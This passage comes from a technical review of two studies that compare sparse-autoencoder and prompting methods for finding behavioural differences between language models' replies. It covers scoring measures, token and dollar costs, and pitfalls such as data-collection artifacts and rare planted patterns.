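| GPT-OSS-120B and nine models | 22.4 (4) | 7.1 (5) | 16.6 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine models | 26.1 (2) | 7.6 (1) | 13.1 (1) |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 5.9 (4) | 3.7 (6) | 3.3 (4) |
| "Deployed" prompt and no prompt | 16.0 (5) | 11.9 (8) | 10.0 (10) |
| "Evaluated" prompt and no prompt | 18.6 (6) | 8.5 (9) | 13.8 (9) |

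The SAE has the highest average in every row, and its lead is widest against nine models. But an average over so few hypotheses is easy to distort. The four hypotheses that passed for Grok-4 are that it offers further help (+46.3), asks for more context (+45.6), qualifies how reliable its information is (+20.4), and admits that it may have misunderstood the request (+19.3). Offering help and asking for context often happen in the same closing sentence. Counting them as one hypothesis, at +46.3, lowers the average from 32.9 to 28.7. If a method produced five hypotheses that all described this habit, it would average about 46.

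LLM-C found the same habit, with a verified difference of 46.1. Its average is much lower because its list also includes three hypotheses below 5 points. The average therefore penalises a method for reporting small differences, even if they are real. The largest difference that each method found doesn't have this problem:

| Comparison | SAE | LLM-S | LLM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine models | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
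| GPT-OSS-120B and nine models | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine models | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| "Deployed" prompt and no prompt | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| "Evaluated" prompt and no prompt | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

The SAE still comes first in all six rows, but LLM-C is within 4 points of it in all except Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaVA-Next. For LLaVA-Next, the SAE's lead depends on a single hypothesis, that the replies appeal to common knowledge. This hypothesis probably reflects stray words such as "everybody". Without it, the SAE's average would be 2.6, lower than either baseline's.

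Hypotheses within each list also overlap when only the system prompt changes. LLM-C's top two hypotheses for the "deployed" prompt both describe a structured, step-by-step explanation before the code. Most of the SAE's five hypotheses are variations on the same theme. Ten passing hypotheses can therefore amount to three or four distinct findings.

### Verification and coverage

Jiang and colleagues report that a larger share of the SAE's hypotheses than of LLM-C's passed verification in the comparisons with nine models, and a similar share in the others. Part of this advantage comes from proposing fewer hypotheses. The SAE's summarising prompt allows a shorter list, whereas LLM-C has to label every cluster, even weak ones. LLM-C always forms ten clusters, so it should always produce ten hypotheses, which makes its verification rate 50% for Grok-4, 50% for GPT-OSS-120B and 10% for Gemini 2.5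 Pro. Only four of the SAE's hypotheses passed for Grok-4, so the SAE's rate can exceed LLM-C's 50% only if it proposed seven or fewer.

An analyst may well prefer the shorter list, since each false hypothesis takes time to reject. Despite the SAE's higher rate, all three methods produced a similar number of hypotheses that passed across the three comparisons with nine models: 10 for the SAE, 9 for LLM-S and 11 for LLM-C.

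Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one hypothesis is true only of the target's reply. The SAE's coverage was also higher against nine models, and similar or slightly lower when there were only two corpora. List length may explain some of this too, because for the two system prompts the baselines had eight to ten passing hypotheses each and the SAE had five or six, so the baselines had more chances to match any given reply. Jiang and colleagues conclude that prompting remains useful for simpler comparisons, or when cost is not a constraint.

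### Why more models favour the SAE

Jiang and colleagues suggest that prompting does worse when the target is compared with many models because notes have to be compressed into short descriptions, which makes it hard to pick out something only the target does. The SAE method counts a fixed set of properties in every document, so it can combine evidence from 1,000 prompts without rewording anything.

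The hypotheses about GPT-OSS-120B illustrate the problem. The SAE hypothesis describes a Markdown table and has a difference of 38.1 points. The LLM-C hypothesis also focuses on tables and has a difference of 34.6. The LLM-S hypothesis combines tables with numbered sections and clear headings, and its difference is only 7.7. Many chatbots use headings, so this broader description also fits the other models' replies. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B uses tables in 60% of its replies and the next model in 22%, but 95% and 87% of their replies, respectively, have some visible structure. The broader wording alone would then reduce the difference from 38 points to 8.

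The same thing seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SAE's top hypothesis is that replies begin with an eager affirmation such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", with a difference of 50.9 points. LLM-C's hypothesis was also about the openings, but described them as conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative. The difference was only 13.1 points, so that description must fit many other models' openings too.

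The scoring rule probably contributes too. The judge's counts and the SAE's latent counts both compare rates over the whole corpus, whereas the prompting baselines start from notes on what only the target does on each prompt. Such notes become rarer as models are added. In the earlier example, the target that often offers further help is the only model to do so on 45% of prompts when there is one other model, but on 19% when there are nine. The baselines' disadvantage therefore largely disappears with only two corpora, which fits the coverage and verification results.

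### A stronger prompting pipeline

Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time. Their prompting pipeline also starts with a language model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads both replies to a prompt and writes a note on each difference. The pipeline then replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in the notes with the same placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. It separately records which model each note was about.

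An embedding model turns the notes into vectors, and two further steps reduce each vector to 30 numbers. HDBSCAN then clusters the notes by finding regions where many lie close together. Unlike the k-means algorithm in LLM-C, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave out isolated notes. Notes about a rare but consistent difference can therefore form their own cluster instead of joining one of ten large ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one hypothesis per cluster, and the majority of the cluster's notes determines which model the hypothesis applies to.

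The SAE pipeline also changed. The reader model now receives the prompts too, but max-pooling still covers only the reply's tokens, so a latent that fires only on the prompt doesn't count. The summariser produces 40 hypotheses instead of 10, to match the longer lists from prompting. A language model then rewrites the SAE's hypotheses in the same format as the others so that phrasing doesn't affect the scores.

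### Measuring the quality of a hypothesis

Kempf and colleagues argue that a good hypothesis should generalise to new prompts, interest the people who use it, and be neither too narrow nor too broad. To test generalisation, they collected replies to 500 prompts that neither method had used. The judge reads a prompt with both replies, in random order and without the models' names, and decides which reply fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. Let J be 1 if the judge chooses the model that the hypothesis predicts, −1 if it chooses the other model, and 0 if it chooses neither. Over n prompts,

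frequency = (number of prompts where J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of prompts where J = 1) / (number of prompts where J ≠ 0).

For example, the prompting pipeline's hypothesis about tables in Gemini's replies had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%. It applied to 57 of the 500 prompts, and the judge picked the predicted version on 55 of them. A hypothesis with no real difference behind it would have an accuracy of about 50%. The two numbers can be combined into something close to a verified difference:

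frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

For the tables, this is about 10.6 percentage points.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and abstraction, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The raters had to assume that the hypothesis was true. A hypothesis is interesting if it isn't obvious and would matter to a practitioner, for example because it affects safety or usability. Abstraction runs from single words and punctuation marks (1) to a model's general way of dealing with users (5). A higher abstraction score isn't necessarily better, since "produces better responses" is abstract but not very useful.

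They also report an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original 1,000 prompts. Rejected hypotheses do not go on to the main test, so a method can propose many bad hypotheses without lowering its accuracy.

### Results on three pairs of models

All the prompts came from WildChat. Two of the three pairs consisted of an open model and a version that researchers had fine-tuned to have a particular flaw. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on risky financial advice, which is known to make a model give harmful advice more generally, and Google's Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair was the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

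| Average score | Prompting | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma pairs | Above 87% | Above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini pair | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma pair | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen pair | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, Gemma pair | 4.17 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over all pairs | 3.8–4.3 | 2.4–3.5 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that prompting performs about as well as the SAE while typically finding more abstract differences. The methods differ most consistently in abstraction. Prompting also usually had a higher acceptance rate, especially on the Gemma pair. Only 15 SAE hypotheses count towards the Gemma averages, apparently because the judge rejected most of the 40, so the SAE's higher frequency on this pair is weak evidence.

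On the Qwen pair, both methods found the harmful advice. The prompting pipeline reported that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, which applied to 3.4% of the new prompts with 100% accuracy. The SAE method gave a broader description of advice that may be harmful or goes against common practice, often presented as an oversimplified or overconfident solution. This applied to 17.2% of prompts with 96.5% accuracy. Only prompting found that the fine-tuned model made up facts and that its replies were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

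The ratings of these hypotheses raise doubts about the interestingness score. The plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67, while the SAE's version scored 4.33. An SAE hypothesis that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions also scored 4.33. A safety team would surely care most about the dangerous advice and very little about the connecting words. The raters may have rewarded unusual detail.

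On the Gemma pair, neither method found the assumption about gender. Both found side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter and more repetitive replies. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. They generated 200 replies from each model to each of these prompts. According to the judge, both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The failure is therefore weak evidence about either method, because the replies contained almost no difference to find.

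The Gemini pair is the only one without a planted flaw, and the only one where the SAE's accuracy was clearly higher on average. Both methods found the tables, headings and lists, but the SAE also directly identified the increase in mathematical notation. Kempf and colleagues describe the two methods as closely matched here, and the 9-point gap may be partly due to chance. The gap still matters for the comparison with the earlier study, because if two hypotheses have the same frequency, one with an accuracy of 72.3% has a net difference about two-thirds larger than one with 63.4%. Measured by the size of the differences, the SAE may well have done better on this pair.

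Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that starts from single tokens, without an SAE or notes on whole replies. They looked for the tokens where the two models' predictions disagreed most, let each model continue from there 20 times, and had a language model describe how the continuations differed. They mostly found differences in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text. They suspect that any method that starts from single tokens will have trouble producing abstract hypotheses.

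### Reconciling the two studies

Although their conclusions differ, both studies used the same kind of SAE pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Flash for labels, notes and judgements. They differ mainly in what they compared and how they scored it.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corpora | Ten models at once, or two corpora | Two models |
| Prompts | Chat and coding | Chat |
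| Prompting baseline | Summaries, or ten fixed clusters | Flexible clusters, with notes on both models |
| Input to the reader model | Replies only | Prompts and replies |
| SAE hypotheses | At most 10 | 40 |
| Judge | Reads one reply at a time | Compares two replies |
| Test documents | The same as for the hypotheses | New |
| Main measures | Size of difference, verification, coverage | Accuracy, frequency, interestingness, abstraction |

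The number of models compared probably matters most. Jiang and colleagues found the SAE's largest advantage when they compared one model with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues didn't test. With two corpora, Jiang and colleagues found similar verification rates and no SAE advantage in coverage, so the two studies largely agree on that case.

The better baseline also matters, since LLM-C could use only ten clusters and recorded only the target's traits. Neither study ran the old and new baselines on the same replies, so it is impossible to tell how much this contributed. The most useful missing experiment would be to run the newer pipeline on Grok-4 and the nine models compared with it. The pipeline would need some changes first, because it assigns each note to one of two models.

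Different types of judge may also favour different methods. A judge that reads one reply at a time is well suited to concrete descriptions such as "contains a Markdown table", but less suited to "significantly shorter", because it has no second reply for comparison. The comparative judge found that "significantly shorter" applied to 82.6% of prompts in the Qwen pair, with 94.2% accuracy. The later study therefore gives more weight to differences of degree, which prompting is good at finding.

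Requiring 40 hypotheses from the SAE could have lowered both its abstraction score and its acceptance rate, because a summariser that must fill 40 places is less likely to merge related latents and more likely to use weak ones. This can't explain the whole gap in abstraction, though. Jiang and colleagues also noticed a gap when they used at most ten hypotheses. The SAE produced more fine-grained ones, such as "asking clarifying question", while prompting produced broader ones, such as "flawed reasoning".

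The studies aren't fully independent. Neel Nanda is an author of both, and Nick Jiang advised the later team on technical questions. This overlap makes it less likely that the later team misunderstood the SAE method or set it up badly, but it also means outsiders have yet to confirm either result. A bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash could also affect both results.

No one appears to have repeated either comparison with newer language models. Kempf and colleagues expect both pipelines to improve as language models do. Prompting might improve more, because it uses a language model for the whole search. In the sparse autoencoder pipeline, a better language model can improve the labels and summaries but can't add latents to an existing dictionary.

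### Agents that choose their own prompts

Both studies search a fixed set of replies, but anyone with access to the models can also look for differences by asking them new questions. Google DeepMind tested this with an agent, a language model that writes prompts, reads replies from two models, and decides what to ask next. It has up to ten turns and is told to assume that the models are identical until it finds strong evidence otherwise. In 50 runs per pair, it found differences that a general set of chat prompts could easily miss. For example, when asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both gender and name. The agent rarely reported differences between two copies of the same model. When the researchers planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions,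 it was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. On the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, it also missed the assumption and reported shorter replies with less formatting, much as Kempf and colleagues had found. Google DeepMind did not compare the agent with an SAE, and the approach can't be used on newspapers or other finished texts because it needs new replies to compare.

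## What each method costs

Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens each method used to produce its hypotheses. The counts include relabelling the latents but not judging the hypotheses. LLM-S and LLM-C are the prompting baselines that use summaries and clusters, respectively. All figures are in millions of tokens.

| Comparison | SAE: reader model | SAE: labels and summary | SAE: total | LLM-S | LLM-C |
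|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Two system prompts, each against none | 6.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

Prompting used 7.2 and 7.9 times as many tokens as the SAE in the first row, 2.4 and 1.9 times as many in the second, and 2.1 and 1.8 times as many in the third. Rounded, these ratios give the claimed range of two to eight times. The upper end comes entirely from the comparisons with nine other models.

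The team's August 2025 post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, listed 3.3 million tokens for the summarising baseline on LLaVA-Next, almost five times the SAE's 0.7 million. The paper lists about half as many tokens for that baseline. The SAE's count and the first row are unchanged, so the team probably reran or recounted only this baseline.

### Encoding each document once

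The three comparisons in the first row use the same ten sets of replies, one from each model. The reader model encodes each set once, and all three comparisons reuse those encodings. The baselines read all ten sets again for each of the three targets. If the SAE method also had to encode everything three times, it would use 3 × 2.4 + 1.1 = 8.3 million tokens, and prompting would use about three times as many tokens as the SAE method instead of seven or eight times as many. Reuse saves less in the third row, because its two comparisons share only the replies without a system prompt.

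The stored encodings can also be reused when a new model comes out. The analyst encodes only the new model's replies, without rereading the ten older sets. Trying a different threshold or ranking also uses no additional reader tokens. But the stored encodings only work with the same reader and SAE, so switching to a better SAE means encoding every document again.

Giving the model all ten replies in a single prompt and asking what is distinctive about each of the three targets would avoid some of the baselines' repetition and cut the input by two thirds.

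The encoding count for the ten models also looks low. It implies 240 tokens per reply, or 2,400 for ten replies to one prompt. But LLM-C used about 8,800 Gemini tokens per prompt in each comparison, which leaves 6,400 for instructions, notes and any hidden reasoning. The same calculation leaves about 660 and 930 in the other two settings. The replies may have been much longer, with the encoding count covering only part of them. If they averaged 800 tokens, encoding them all would take 8 million tokens, and prompting would use only about three times as many tokens as the SAE.

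### Larger corpora and more of them

Some of the SAE's token use is fixed, because labelling 200 latents takes about the same work however many documents there are. In the LLaVA-Next comparison, the SAE used 340 reader tokens per prompt plus 360,000 tokens for labels and the summary. LLM-S used 1,700 tokens per prompt, and LLM-C used 1,300. At these rates, LLM-S uses fewer tokens than the SAE below about 265 prompts, and LLM-C does below about 375. With 10,000 prompts, LLM-S would use 4.5 times as many tokens as the SAE.

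Now suppose an analyst has k corpora and wants to compare every pair, which makes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Each corpus has 1,000 replies of 170 tokens, as in the LLaVA-Next comparison, and the other costs are also the same. In millions of tokens,

SAE = 0.17k + 0.36 × k(k − 1)/2

LLM-S = 1.7 × k(k − 1)/2.

Encoding grows in proportion to k, but labelling grows with the number of pairs, as prompting does. LLM-S can therefore never use more than 4.7 times (1.7/0.36) as many tokens as the SAE method. To save more tokens, the analyst has to reuse the labels as well.

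The final summary probably uses about 0.07 million of the 0.36 million tokens, since its prompt includes two example replies for each of 200 latents. That leaves about 1,450 tokens to label each latent. The "shared labels" column assumes that the top-200 lists contain at most 2,000 different latents in total, and that a language model labels each one once.

| Corpora | Pairs | SAE, new labels for each pair | SAE, shared labels | LLM-S |
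|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 45 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| 20 | 190 | 71.8 | 19.6 | 323 |

With 20 corpora and shared labels, LLM-S uses about 16 times as many tokens as the SAE, but shared labels may fit some corpora poorly.

An analyst who prefers prompting can avoid most of this growth by comparing every corpus with one reference. For ten corpora, that takes nine comparisons and 15.3 million tokens instead of 76.5 million. The SAE would need only 4.9 million tokens for the same nine comparisons. The results also give less information about the other pairs. If two chatbots are both more formal than the reference, the analyst can't tell from the notes which is more formal.

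### From tokens to dollars

Token counts alone don't determine cost because token prices differ. In May 2026, tokenmark (2026), a site that tracks model prices, listed Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. tokenmark's *Together AI API pricing* (2026) lists Llama 3.3 70B at $0.88 per million tokens, read or written. The cloud provider DigitalOcean charges $0.99 for another Llama-based model of the same size. Reading a token with the SAE's reader model therefore costs about three times as much as reading one with Gemini.

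Running Llama on one's own hardware can be much cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost at $0.22 per million tokens for a large company that owns its Nvidia H100 chips. That figure covers a mix of input and output tokens. Processing only input should cost less, because the model can process many input tokens at once and the SAE only needs activations from layer 50 of 80. An analyst who rents chips and leaves them idle between jobs will pay more.

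The next table applies these prices to the token counts. LLM-C passed 0.3 million tokens to its embedding model for LLaVA-Next and 1.2 million in each of the other settings, which gives a rough minimum for how much Gemini wrote in the baselines. For the SAE, the table assumes that Gemini wrote a twentieth of its tokens. The table leaves out embedding costs.

| Comparison | SAE, hosted reader | SAE, own hardware | LLM-S | LLM-C |
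|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | $2.56 | $0.98 | $10.23 | $10.53 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | $0.45 | $0.22 | $1.17 | $0.96 |
| Two system prompts, each against none | $5.99 | $1.84 | $7.26 | $6.27 |

At the hosted price, the SAE is barely cheaper than LLM-C for the system prompts, where the reader accounts for most of the SAE's tokens. Google also offers a 50% discount for jobs that can wait, as this kind of analysis can. The discount would lower the cost for the system prompts to about $3.14 with LLM-C but only to $5.77 with the SAE, unless the reader's host offered a similar discount.

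Newer language models shift the cost comparison the other way. Google is temporarily charging $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists $3.75 per million output tokens. At these prices, LLM-S would cost about $23 for the comparisons with nine models, and the SAE would cost about $3.10.

For corpora of a thousand replies, an hour of the analyst's time probably costs more than any entry in the table. The difference in cost between methods matters more for someone who compares millions of documents or repeats the analysis with every new model.

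Kempf and colleagues report no token counts or costs for either method. Their prompting pipeline has much the same steps as LLM-C, so it probably costs about the same for replies of the same length.

### Costs that someone pays once

The token counts and dollar estimates don't include training the SAE, which Goodfire released for free (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Neuronpedia lists public SAEs for several newer families of open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. An analyst whose texts suit none of them would have to pay to train one, which could cost far more than the comparison.

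Labelling all 65,536 latents in the dictionary is another one-off cost. At 1,450 tokens per latent, it would take about 95 million tokens, or roughly $40 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neuronpedia has free labels, but some aren't usable. For example, its label for latent 45,033 is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", a list of words in several languages with no obvious connection.

Running the reader has also become less convenient, while prompting requires only an account with a provider. Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's own service, which the company has since deprecated, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Ordinary hosting services return generated text rather than internal activations, so their prices are only a rough guide to the cost of running the reader. Neuronpedia provides the same SAE through a software package and an online service.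 Otherwise, the analyst has to run the model, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, more than a single H100 can hold.

Latent activations take little storage. About 121 latents fire on each token, and recording each one's index and strength takes about four bytes, so the 2.4 million tokens from the ten models would need about 1.2 gigabytes. Recording only whether each latent fired takes 8 kilobytes per reply, or 82 megabytes for all 10,000 replies.

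### Judging can cost more than discovery

Checking equally long lists of hypotheses takes the same number of judge calls with either method. Jiang and colleagues' judge needs a separate call for each document and hypothesis, so ten hypotheses about LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B require 20,000 calls. If each call uses a 170-token reply, 300 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of reasoning and answer, the total is 11.4 million tokens, 16 times as many as the SAE method used to find the hypotheses.

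LLM-S uses 2.4 times as many tokens as the SAE method for discovery, but only about 8% more once judging is included (13.1 million compared with 12.1 million). Judging costs about $7.80, while discovery costs $0.45 with the SAE and $1.17 with LLM-S. Judging also shrinks the SAE's advantage with nine other models, where judging ten hypotheses for each of three targets takes 300,000 calls.

An analyst who wants to save money should therefore start by reducing the judge's token use. Kempf and colleagues' judge handles up to ten hypotheses in one call, reads both replies together, and gives only its verdicts. This would cut the calls for LLaVA-Next from 20,000 to 1,000. With 1,000 tokens per call for the instructions and hypotheses and 100 for the answer, the judge would use about 1.4 million tokens, an eighth as many. Neither study tests whether a judge makes more mistakes when it considers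 ten hypotheses at once and writes no reasoning.

Judging only a sample of each corpus also reduces the cost. With 400 documents per corpus, a difference between 30% and 20% is more than three standard errors. Detecting small differences still requires the full corpora.

### When a single prompt is cheaper

For a quick look at two corpora, a single prompt with a sample from each costs less than either method. Fifty replies per corpus, at 170 tokens each, come to 17,000 tokens, about a fortieth of what the SAE used on LLaVA-Next. Processing them with Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost half a cent. That is enough to notice a habit that appears in 60% of one model's replies and 20% of another's, since the samples would contain about 30 examples and 10. If the rates were 12% and 7%, the samples would contain about six examples and three or four, a difference that could easily be chance.

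Even the full corpora can be cheap to read once. All 2,000 replies from LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B total 340,000 tokens, half of the SAE's total. They fit in the million-token context window that Google lists for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could read them for about 10 cents. A stronger model costs more, partly because some providers charge extra for long prompts. DigitalOcean's price for Claude Opus 4.6 doubles to $10 per million tokens when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, so one reading would cost $3.40.

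The savings disappear if the analyst has to repeat the prompt. The answer can change with the order of the documents, so a careful analyst might run the prompt on ten shuffled orders, which would take 3.4 million tokens, twice as many as LLM-S. Providers do offer caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. On one model, Google has charged a fifth of the normal input price for cached text, plus an hourly storage fee. Caching makes it cheaper to ask several questions about the same documents, but it doesn't help with shuffling because it generally works only if the text stays in the same order.

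## Small, surface-level and missed differences

A single prompt with fifty replies per corpus takes very little compute, but it reveals only obvious differences. A difference can be subtle because it is rare, fine-grained or abstract. A rare difference, such as dangerous advice in 3% of a chatbot's replies, affects few documents. A fine-grained difference, such as a preference for one kind of dash, may affect most documents but lies in a detail of the wording. An abstract difference, such as a habit of arguing from weak evidence, lies in how a text works as a whole.

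The SAE method is well suited to finding fine-grained differences. The SAE encodes every token, so a latent can fire on a detail as minor as a certain type of dash. A language model comparing two replies mentions only some of their differences, usually those in content, tone or structure. Prompting is therefore better suited to abstract differences, which is consistent with its higher abstraction scores in Kempf and colleagues' study.

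Neither method has a clear advantage for rare differences. Counting can detect a property in three documents out of a thousand, but Jiang and colleagues then discard it because the difference is below their threshold. Prompting can find a rare difference if it is striking, such as harmful advice, but an unremarkable one will probably be left out when a model summarises the notes.

A search test by Jiang and colleagues gives some evidence about which properties latents capture. They wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts, and a language model judged which texts had each property. One method ranked the texts by latents with labels similar to the query. Another used embeddings, with a language model first expanding the query into example phrases. A score of 1 means that every text with the property ranked above every text without it. These queries are among those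 with the largest gaps:

| Property | Latents | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mixes languages | 0.810 | 0.235 |
| Text has a question-and-answer layout | 0.945 | 0.513 |
| Prompt contains emojis | 0.480 | 0.066 |
| Reply is brief | 0.434 | 0.657 |
| Reply keeps up a persona | 0.271 | 0.540 |
| Abstract reports a negative result | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Latents did best on properties that a few tokens reveal, and worse on brevity, which no single token shows. One exception is angry or hostile language. Anger often shows in individual words, but latents scored only 0.176, compared with 0.462 for embeddings. The label of the best-matching latent was about hostile actions rather than hostile language, so the choice of latent may explain the low score.

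### Corrupted characters and stray words

The most striking fine-grained difference Jiang and colleagues found is that GPT-OSS-120B's replies contain corrupted characters. The judge found them 35.4 percentage points more often in these replies than in those of the next model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Only the difference in the use of tables was larger, yet neither prompting baseline produced a verified hypothesis about corrupted characters.

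The software that collected GPT-OSS-120B's replies may have introduced the corruption. The example in the hypothesis looks like a mangled form of "\u00e2", the code for the letter â. This letter often appears when software misreads a curly apostrophe or a long dash. Modern text files store each of these characters as three bytes, and a program that assumes an older standard displays the first byte as â. GPT-OSS-120B may use more curly apostrophes and long dashes than other models. In that case, the models would still differ in their punctuation, but users would never see corrupted text. Comparing a few replies with the model's raw output would show whether the software caused the corruption.

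LLaVA-Next's replies contain stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" 8.6 points more often than Vicuna-7B's. In one example, LLaVA-Next uses an ordinary sentence to refuse a request for sexual talk, then adds "nobody likes a dirty talker" without a capital letter. The 8.6 comes from the paper's table of highlights, but the full list of verified hypotheses has no entry for stray words. The closest entry is about appeals to common knowledge, perhaps because a language model was given many replies with "everybody" marked and misclassified a glitch as a rhetorical habit.

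Fine-tuning could have caused the glitch, but so could the software that ran the model. A chatbot ends its reply with a special token, and if the software doesn't stop at this token, the model keeps writing. Generating the replies again with the developers' own code would help distinguish the two explanations.

The source of another odd phrase, "I hope it is correct", is clearer. Many answers to mathematics problems in the training data for Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, include the phrase because the language model that wrote them had instructions to use it. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 of the training examples to find which latents in the prompts tend to occur with which latents in the replies. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the replies.

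The phrase therefore began as an accident of data collection, but Tulu-3 learned it. The model uses it on new mathematics problems that have several parts and mention a character, and on some similar coding problems. The standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never uses the phrase. When the team asked a language model to find correlations in the same training data, it missed this one.

### When the two corpora end differently

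An accident of how texts were collected can also look like a difference between their authors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether latents help to classify text, using 113 datasets. In one dataset, a single latent separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance.

The latent fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The classifier used only the activation at the last token, so this small difference was enough to tell them apart. The difference probably reflects how the dataset was prepared rather than how people and ChatGPT write.

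Discovering this did not require an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, directly on the reader model's activations and ran it on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which points to the same flaw. The SAE was more convenient because Neuronpedia already has examples of where its latents fire.

Counting the documents in which the latent fires would probably have missed the difference. Nearly every text contains a full stop, so the latent would fire in almost all documents of both corpora. Missing it may be an advantage if the analyst wants to ignore such accidents, but not if they are checking a dataset for flaws.

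In another dataset, a latent for strings of numbers picked out headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782. The reason is not clear from the latent's topic, so an analyst would have to look at the marked tokens and find out where the headlines came from. Removing trailing spaces and converting both corpora to the same character encoding before comparing them would prevent some of these problems.

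### Rare patterns planted in a corpus

To test how well latents reveal rare patterns, Jiang and colleagues added ten machine-written texts to 990 texts from the Pile. They planted Croatian texts with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic style. The task was to find these unusual combinations without knowing what they were.

For each pair of latents i and j, a program calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information,

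NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))] / (−log P(i, j)),

where P(i) is the share of texts in which latent i fires and P(i, j) is the share in which both fire. The score is 0 if the two latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Suppose a Croatian latent fires only in the ten planted texts, and an emoji latent fires in those ten and ten others. The score is log 50 / log 100, or about 0.85. The program kept pairs with high scores and dissimilar labels, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

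This recovered all the planted combinations, whereas the language model's success had depended on the order of the texts. The team then repeated the test with 10,000 texts, and the latents again recovered the combinations. The language model read the texts in ten batches of 1,000 and could list up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each combination, depending on the share of planted texts.

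| Planted combination | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

An analyst who combined all ten batches would usually have seen each pattern at least once, but mixed in with up to a hundred other suggestions. The latents also produce many candidates, and these were scored leniently. The team identified relevant pairs by keyword, so a pair labeled "Russian" and "emoji" counted as finding the Croatian texts. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to read the list and work out what the pair meant.

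The result applies only partly to comparing two corpora. It suggests that latents can detect a property present in 1% of texts, which a comparison also requires. But NPMI can give rare pairs a high score, whereas the frequency difference is always small for a property that is rare in both corpora. If the ten Croatian texts were in corpus A and corpus B had none, the latent's difference would be 0.01, and the 0.03 threshold would remove it.

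Lowering the threshold would not be enough. A latent that fires in ten documents will have all ten in the same corpus by chance about once in 500 tries, and the search covers 65,536 latents. To pass the Bonferroni correction, a latent would have to fire in at least 22 documents of A and none of B. Searching for combinations is even harder, because there are about 2.1 billion pairs of latents.

### Properties without a latent

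The SAE method can only count features in its dictionary, which is probably why the smaller Gemma dictionary missed the planted Croatian texts. Jiang and colleagues recovered some of the planted combinations with the larger dictionary, but with much more noise.

Even a large dictionary may lack latents for rare properties. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, but three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most frequent. The SAEs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, because common features contribute most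 to it.

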